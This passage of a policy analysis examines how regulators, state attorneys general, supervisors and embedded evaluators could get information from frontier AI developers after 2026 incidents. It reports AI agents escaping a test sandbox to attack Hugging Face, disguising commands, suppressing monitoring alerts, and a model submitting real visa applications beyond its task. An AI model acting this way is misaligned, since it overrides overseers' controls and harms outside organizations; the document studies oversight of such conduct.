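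The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected organizations in the EU, Bloomberg reports.

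On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Whether the Act covers a model still under test

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say these provisions put testing outside the AI Office's authority. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack fits the exemption well, since OpenAI did not intend to release it.

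The Commission can point to Article 55, which obliges providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic (large-scale) risks, including those that stem from a model's development. That wording would make little sense if the law did not cover models before their release. Bloomberg's sources similarly say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The defence can reply that Article 55 binds only providers of models that meet the definition, and that an unreleased research model does not meet it.

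Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and agents running code on Hugging Face's servers were in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose, to gather data about how a system performs. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox, so treating their escape as a real-world test would stretch that definition.

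The Commission's best argument is narrower. Perhaps 35 of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not run on the research model, and OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold. OpenAI could say that this version was not the product because the classifiers were off. But a provider's continuing duties for a released model include evaluating it, and how it does so is surely relevant to whether it is complying. If so, the Commission could demand records of the test environment that the two models shared, even if the research model is exempt.

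This dispute affects access to evidence before it affects fines. A company that is sure of the exemption can refuse to answer questions about unreleased models, which outsiders are least likely to know about. The FTC doesn't have this problem, because its power depends on a possible deception rather than on whether the model is for sale. California's suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which also have no research exemption.

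### Delaware's conditions and Delaware's subpoena

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had unusual power over OpenAI in 2025 because Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, and OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit all of humanity. When OpenAI proposed to restructure its business, she opened a review that lasted more than a year, with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. On 28 October 2025 she announced that she did not object. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticized the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, together won.

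*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists terms that give information mostly to people inside OpenAI. The foundation gets access to the company's research, AI models and employees to help it pursue its mission. Jennings was to get advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. The agreements with the two states also provide for two meetings a year with the foundation's board and four with senior staff, though her announcement does not list these.

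So she could expect to hear if OpenAI planned to change who appoints its directors, but nothing in the announced conditions entitled her to incident records, test results or logs. She could ask about them at a meeting, but the staff could choose how to answer. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, receives what the company's directors receive, which is only what management has already shown them. If management did not pass on the warnings of June and early July 2026 to the directors, this condition gave him no right to see them, and he would have had to use the foundation's broader access to find them.

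A year after Jennings gave her approval, her department served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The subpoena put her in the same position as the attorneys general who had never negotiated with the company.

Jennings might have done better to bargain for information in 2025. OpenAI badly wanted the restructuring, and SoftBank, one of its largest investors, could cut its investment if the company had not finished by the end of the year. Jennings could have asked OpenAI to send her office every incident report that reached the safety committee, along with a count of those that did not. She lost this leverage once she issued the statement.

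Her choice had some justification. The fight in 2025 was over whether the nonprofit would keep control, and no AI agent had yet broken into another company in this way. A state law office with standing access to OpenAI's incident reports would also have needed people who could understand them. The conditions may still help her, because she can check the subpoenaed records against them. She can ask whether the committee heard about the June alert. If it did not, she will know that the safeguards she negotiated failed to inform the people they were meant to inform.

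### What a demand cannot produce

A company can hand over only information it has. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off and in a properly sealed environment, would still look for a way out. If OpenAI never ran that test, no document contains the answer. The FTC can order a company to write a report from facts it already holds, as it did with the salt producers, but an order to run a new experiment would be a different kind of demand. A company that expects demands for information therefore has some reason to avoid tests that might produce awkward results, or at least not to write them up. The European Commission, by contrast, can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act.

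Records may also be gone before a subpoena arrives. Alabama's lawyers ordered OpenAI to preserve all relevant records and explain the loss of any it no longer had, but that order could not restore logs that a system had deleted in June. Some gaps in the records may not result from any person's decision. In October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

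Companies usually answer large demands by running agreed keywords through selected people's files, which can miss important documents. OpenAI's staff did not connect their agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, so what they wrote on 27 June about odd network traffic and a message board is unlikely to mention Hugging Face. A search for that name would bring up thousands of documents about the aftermath but probably miss the earlier warning. An investigator who knew to add "ExploitGym" would probably find it.

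Disputes over legal privilege can delay disclosure for years. In 2009 the FTC subpoenaed the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim about a settlement with a competitor. The two sides were still arguing over privilege in 2018, when a federal appeals court ruled for the company on the remaining documents. Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a company cannot withhold an AI agent's log by emailing it to its general counsel. It may, however, be able to withhold an inquiry into what went wrong. After a security breach, many companies have their lawyers hire the outside investigators so that they can claim the findings as legal advice. This sometimes works, but in 2020 a judge made Capital One hand over such a report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for ordinary business reasons.

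Trade secrets seldom justify refusing a demand. The FTC has to keep what it receives confidential, and the AI Act requires the European Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code. But companies can bargain over who may read sensitive material, on which computers and for how long, which takes time. With several states, the FTC and the Commission asking at once, OpenAI may also worry that the least secure of them will leak what it hands over.

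Regulators also have to understand the material they receive. A lawyer who spent ten seconds on each of the 1.2 million message-board entries that METR's investigators received would need more than 3,300 hours, or about twenty months of full-time work. Ten seconds is little time to judge a message from one AI agent to another, especially when some agents disguised their commands. By default, Alabama's subpoena calls for documents as 8.5-by-11-inch page images with searchable text. That format suits letters and emails, but matching messages with transcripts, as METR's team did, would require the original data. The subpoena allows the two sides to agree on another format, but the state's lawyers would have to know to ask for it.

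### An owner's question

A director of OpenAI's foundation can request information without a resolution or a 20-day wait. She can call the head of security and have an answer the same afternoon. Trade secrets are no obstacle, and the company can usually show her its lawyers' advice without giving up its privilege against outsiders. It also doesn't matter whether the model is on the market, because the foundation's authority doesn't depend on the AI Act.

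Informal questions also reach people who would never put a worry in writing but might mention it in a hallway, like the employee who knew about the GPT-4 test in India. Once lawyers are collecting documents, staff become more careful about what they write and say. Alabama's subpoena may make this worse, because it requires OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, so the company has to compile a list of its own critics. Some of them may want the state to hear from them, but they might prefer to decide for themselves whether to come forward.

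A director has little power to punish a false answer. If the head of security misleads her, the worst she can do is have him dismissed, so F is zero in the disclosure condition and he compares only q with p. An executive who lies to the FTC under oath risks prosecution, whatever his contract says. Written answers to an agency are therefore less likely to be lies, though lawyers will have drafted them to disclose as little as the question permits.

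An owner can narrow the information gap by asking for records, as Helen Toner did when she wanted proof of the GPT-4 approvals. Her request worked because someone had written the approvals down and OpenAI's management let her see them.

If management refuses, the owner can also go to court. Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can inspect a company's books and records. The company has five business days to respond before the shareholder can sue. Since lawmakers amended the section in 2025, however, even shareholders who win in court can usually get little more than formal papers such as minutes and the material that management gave the board. Directors have a broader right to the company's records, but they have to know which ones to ask for.

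On 7 July 2026, a sworn answer would have revealed no more than an informal one, because OpenAI's incident responders could have told a director or the FTC in good faith that they had dealt with the problem. An outsider would have had to read the board to learn more.

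## Examining a company on site and testing its models

Regulators of banks and nuclear power plants routinely do that kind of reading. Their staff go into the company, choose what to read, and do not need to suspect a problem first.

### Banks and reactors

US regulators must examine most banks on site at least once a year, though small, healthy banks can go 18 months. Examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They spend much of their time on loans, picking a sample, reading the files and judging how likely each borrower is to repay. If the bank's staff have marked 5 loans in 100 as doubtful and the examiners would mark 15, the examiners learn that the loans are worse than the books show and that they shouldn't rely on the staff's judgement.

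At the end of the examination, the examiners grade the bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to markets. The bank is not allowed to disclose its grades. The examiners tell the directors what to fix and by when, and later check whether the bank has done it. If it hasn't, the regulator can impose orders and fines. In serious cases it can remove an executive and ban them from banking, which is the closest most regulators come to an owner's power to replace managers.

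Examiners work on the largest banks all year. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout, Hirtle and colleagues, 2015) reported that the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest in 2014. But banks don't always fix the problems examiners find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank act.

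The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stations resident inspectors at operating plants, normally at least two to a site. Its rules give them immediate access on the same terms as regular employees, and forbid plant staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived. Workers may talk to inspectors in private, and employers may not punish them for it. The NRC reassigns inspectors after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. Unlike the bank regulators, it publishes most of its findings.

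Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a cavity into the reactor's steel lid over several years, until only a liner less than a centimetre thick held back the coolant. Repair crews came across the cavity in March 2002. Inspectors had worked at the plant throughout, and its staff had known about the acid deposits but not how much damage lay under them.

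### Choosing what to read

A subpoena covers the records its drafter thought to describe, and the company's lawyers decide which ones fit the description. An examiner can start from a complete list, such as a bank's loans or the agents in a test run, and pick from it at random. If one agent in twenty is doing something it shouldn't, an examiner who reads 60 random transcripts has a 95% chance of coming across at least one of those agents. She doesn't need to know about a message board or think of the word "ExploitGym". If only one agent in a thousand is misbehaving, she needs about 3,000 transcripts for the same chance.

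This works only if the list is complete. For example, METR could not tell how common a behaviour was from the transcripts that OpenAI first picked for its investigation. The examiner also has to recognize what she reads, as OpenAI's on-call staff failed to do with the message board on 27 June. An outsider might have been more suspicious, or might have deferred to people who knew the system better.

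An examiner can also ask for work that nobody has done yet. The Federal Reserve makes the largest banks estimate what they would lose in a recession it describes. Similarly, an AI examiner could have OpenAI run GPT-5.6 Sol in a properly sealed environment with its classifiers off and see whether the model looked for a way out.

### What inspections change

Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety regulator used to pick some of its inspections at random from lists of employers in high-hazard industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 of these randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell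 by 26%. The margins of error are wide, but because the regulator chose at random, the difference can't come from its tending to visit employers who were about to improve anyway. The study found no sign of harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

In 1983 the federal agency that oversaw savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Texas and four neighbouring states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff didn't go with it, and the number of examinations fell by roughly a third, though the rules stayed the same. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that thrifts in the region then grew faster and took more risks than thrifts elsewhere, and that their failures cost more. A fall in oil prices hit the same states a few years later, so the evidence that fewer examinations led to more risk-taking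 is stronger than the evidence that they led to costlier failures.

More supervision also seems to help banks that are already supervised. Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts supervises its own banks and spends the most hours on the largest, so a bank near the top of its district can get much more scrutiny than a similar bank in a district with larger ones. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, matched such banks and found that the more closely supervised ones held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

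The timing of inspections matters too. Many American air-quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a public schedule, so polluters can easily find out when they will be measured. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data, which cover every day, and found that particle pollution over monitored areas was slightly lower, by about 1.6%, on days when the monitors were on. The gap was widest when a city risked breaking the federal standard, and cities issued more pollution warnings on monitored days.

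### What an AI examiner would lack

These studies could measure success because somebody other than the inspected company counted the injuries or the bank failures. Nobody outside a frontier developer counts its losses of control, as California's dispute with OpenAI showed. If examiners began work at the three to six leading American developers, it would be hard to tell from the number of reported incidents whether they were helping, because better examination would uncover more incidents. There are also too few developers to choose by lottery which ones to examine and then compare them with the rest.

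Examiners also lack an agreed test for AI models. A bank examiner knows what a bad loan looks like and can wait to see whether the borrower pays. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate when they cover several agents working together instead of a single model. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who investigated the attack with two METR staff, later wrote that the AI systems they had used to read the evidence often left out key details, got things wrong or sounded too confident. An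 examiner would have to read as much text with the same tools.

Zou's finding also applies to AI, but here both the company and the model may behave differently when examined. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, cites earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showing that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. A surprise visit keeps a company from cleaning up before an inspection, but a model may still recognize a test from its contents, so the examiner is better off reading records of ordinary work, where the model has less reason to think it is being tested.

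An annual visit would probably have missed the few weeks that led up to the Hugging Face attack. Examiners would also have to examine models well before release, whereas outsiders have mostly tested the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs.

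The basic method does carry over. Examiners with a right to be on site can choose which records to read, compare their judgement with the staff's, and come back to see what the staff have fixed. The small number of developers helps, because twenty examiners for each of six companies is only 120 people.

### The case for supervising AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes supervision of AI companies, which he defines as combining strong powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it. The law would require companies to accept supervision if they wanted to do certain things, such as train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors would get regular reports, read internal documents, interview staff at every level and sit in on meetings. At first they might mostly spread good practice from one developer to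 another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, take away the company's licence.

Wills argues that supervision suits frontier AI because nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. The worst risks are still speculative and the technology changes quickly, so strict rules could stifle useful work and miss the real dangers. Supervisors can learn about the technology before deciding what to do. They can also find out about unannounced models that a company uses internally, which regulators couldn't subpoena information about unless somebody suspected the models existed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets the demanding conditions for supervision set out in his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, where the goal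 matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work.

A licence also changes the company's position in the disclosure condition. A company that refused its supervisors access would have to stop training, so it would have little to gain by refusing. The chance that someone finds a hidden problem, p, rises for as long as the supervisors stay.

Wills concedes that supervisors may come to side with the companies they oversee, especially because those companies can pay much higher salaries. He suggests moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for one, examining the same question at several companies at once, and dividing the work between overlapping agencies. Some evidence supports the last idea. State and federal regulators take turns examining many American banks on a fixed rotation.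 *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' grades almost twice as often as state examiners did at the same banks, a difference that would have gone unnoticed with only one regulator. Leniency was associated with higher failure rates. The paper found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

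Wills responds to the objection about lack of expertise by arguing that the state can't match industry salaries but can offer people a public purpose and real decisions to make. The UK's AI Security Institute has hired former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, which suggests that he is partly right. It is less clear whether enough such people would join an agency whose main job was enforcement.

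The hardest objection is that an official with the discretion to decide whom to examine and what to punish can also be arbitrary, or be used in a government's quarrels. Wills would limit the mandate to the most capable developers and the gravest risks. That reduces the damage but still leaves plenty of room to favour one of a handful of companies. However, there is good evidence that discretion makes inspectors more effective. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, to double the rate of inspections at some factories, assigning the extra visits at random. These factories complied only slightly better. The regulator's own visits had found more of the worst polluters, and the researchers estimated that inspections it chose cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of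 random ones would.

That advantage depends on inspectors having a good idea where to look. Gujarat's regulator had years of experience with the factories, but an AI supervisor would start with little. It might do best to choose what to inspect mostly at random until it had learned where the problems were.

Supervisors' access would also make them a target for spies and hackers, as Wills acknowledges. Supervisors could reduce the risk by examining models at the company's offices and taking no copies away.

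### Article 92

The European Commission already has a legal power to test AI models, though not to supervise their makers in Wills's sense. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate large-scale risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluations.

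For this purpose it can request access to the model through the interface developers use (an API) or by other technical means, including the source code. The request must include its legal basis, purpose, reasons and a deadline. A provider that doesn't grant access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold another structured dialogue with the company about its own tests and safeguards.

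The Commission could run the sealed-environment test itself if it got GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers off. But Article 92 concerns the model and doesn't provide for entering offices, interviewing engineers or reading agents' logs. The Commission has broader powers over large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, which lets its officials inspect a platform's premises and ask for explanations of its algorithms there. An evaluator with access only to the model might establish that it could break out of a sandbox, but not that it had done so in May or who had known about it.

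The dispute over unreleased models also matters here, since a provider may argue that the Act does not cover a research model at all. By 4 December the Commission had not yet used Article 92 on OpenAI or Anthropic. If it finds their answers to its information requests insufficient, it will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation.

### Access that a company can withdraw

Most outside examination of frontier models happens because the company agrees to it. The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal right of access, yet since 2024 it has tested models from several developers, some of them before release. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute examines whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons, and tries to get around their safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it said that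 it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some took much longer than others, which a request for documents would not have revealed. But a company can delay or refuse access to a model. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a public commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised details of its safety testing.

After the Hugging Face break-in, the companies offered outside evaluators more access. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. He cited bank supervisors as a precedent in the pledge, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

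Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise. On 15 October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

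These terms took some negotiation. As recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but Mother Jones noted that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.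 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the programme looked much like contract work, but he praised the choice of evaluators and welcomed the programme as a first step.

| Evaluator | Host | Time | What it may see | What limits publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | From October 2026 | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see | Narrow redactions |
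| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Material for that chapter | Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redactions; conversations with staff count only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish the point itself |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models, selected tests and transcripts | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |

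A worker at a nuclear plant can raise a concern with the inspector alone, but Apollo's team can't always talk to OpenAI employees privately. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom the company hasn't pre-approved approaches the team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in the report that no assessor has access to the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work.

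Staff already had reason to be careful about talking to evaluators. Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputes his account. If employees believe him, however, an evaluator can work near someone who knows about a fault and never hear of it.

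How much the public learns depends on redactions. On 5 November METR published two reports on Anthropic, from a project that began before the embedding. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speedup would help others go faster.

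METR could still publish a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider reading only the company's report would not have learned of this disagreement.

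The right to describe what a company withheld also helps with the problem Dye identified, that an audience learns nothing from silence if it doesn't know what there was to report. Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then treat a refusal as mildly bad news, so OpenAI has a reason not to refuse.

But Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. That is correct, and all these arrangements differ from a bank examination in this way. A company can end the access when it becomes awkward, which is when it is most useful. An owner could partly solve this problem. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report, and Transluce can raise disputes about access with the committee. The committee could tell management to keep the evaluators on. If it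 also brought in its own examiners and let them choose which records to see, it could learn much of what a supervisor would, at least while the foundation's directors backed it.

### Who picks the auditor

An Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, so a developer can't end the arrangement. Much will then depend on who chooses and who pays the auditor.

Gujarat required many factories to hire an environmental auditor each year, and the factories chose and paid these auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues studied 473 factories and moved about half, chosen at random, to a different system for two years. The new system assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements without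 warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. If every factory that failed its audit was over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 in every 100 that passed. A clean audit therefore lowered the chance that a factory was breaking the rule only from 59% to 56%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and factories cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. These factories got all parts of the new system together, so it is hard to say how much each part contributed.

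Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, though it thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day the evaluation partnership was announced, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, a condition Accenture would not meet.

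METR and Transluce don't take payment from the companies for this work. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Even without payment, an evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

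Illinois or any other state could copy most of Gujarat's package. It could charge developers a fee, as the NRC charges reactor owners, and appoint the auditors itself, so that companies would pay for audits without choosing who did them. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy. Engineers in Gujarat could put a probe back into the same chimney and compare the reading with a numerical limit. Checking an AI auditor's report would require a second team with the same access to logs and models, and few teams are qualified. Reuters reported that labs have also discussed barring evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. With perhaps half a dozen developers and as many credible evaluators, a random draw would often send a team to a company it already knew well.

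## Mandatory reports and penalties for false ones

A reporting duty requires a company to tell an authority when certain things happen, even if nobody asks. Unlike an audit or examination, it doesn't depend on someone being inside the company to notice them. On 7 July 2026, no outsider knew enough to ask OpenAI about its agents' message board, so only the company could have given a warning.

### The parts of a reporting duty

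A mandatory reporting law has to specify which events require a report (the trigger), how soon the company must send it, what it must contain, who receives it, and the penalties for failing to report or lying. Three laws do this for frontier AI. The EU's AI Act covers models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶, and both states fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The last column of the table shows an instruction that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave to AI companies in October 2026.

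| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Super Intelligence Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Critical safety incident, in most cases one that kills or injures someone | Nearly the same as California's | Incidents involving a company's models |
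| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Immediately |
| Content | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, whether it involved internal use | Much the same as in California | Not specified |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Still undecided in October |
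| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None stated |
| Start | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 9 October 2026 |

New York's legislature originally passed fines of $10 million and $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed makes the vague deadline more specific. It gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved.

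### What counts as an incident

New York's law has the shortest deadline, but a deadline matters only if the law requires the incident to be reported, and California's SB 53 might not have required a report of the break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Lastly, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents did disguise their commands, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not of deception. But whether that made a catastrophe materially more likely is a matter of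 opinion, and OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have advised that there was nothing to report.

The broadest definition is in voluntary federal guidance. In October three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Actions that an attacker has induced, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, do not count. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

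The agents' message board, which OpenAI's on-call staff came across on 27 June, looks like a control incident. With New York's 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due by 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the staff who would have had to start the 72-hour count had just advised that the run need not stop, and the word "significant" would have given them a reason not to start it.

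A broad trigger also produces many reports. AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site that campaigns on the subject, and a small state office could not read that many reports. The law could instead require full reports only on serious incidents and a regular count of the rest. California already requires large developers to send it summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. If the law had also required a count of loss-of-control incidents, Attorney General Rob Bonta would not have needed a subpoena to learn that OpenAI had more than 80.

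### What force the White House's instruction has

The Super Intelligence Force acted after Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form. The department processed none of the applications.

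The next day the task force said that AI companies must immediately disclose and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A few days later its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

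A presidential task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies unless Congress has given the executive branch the power to do so. The Biden administration claimed such a power in January 2024, when it began requiring some developers to send it safety test results. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) explains that the administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025. Since October, his officials have mentioned laws that punish companies for causing harm rather than for failing to report it. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, pointed to product liability and corporate responsibility, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how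 the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* notes that legal experts doubt these laws fit AI models well.

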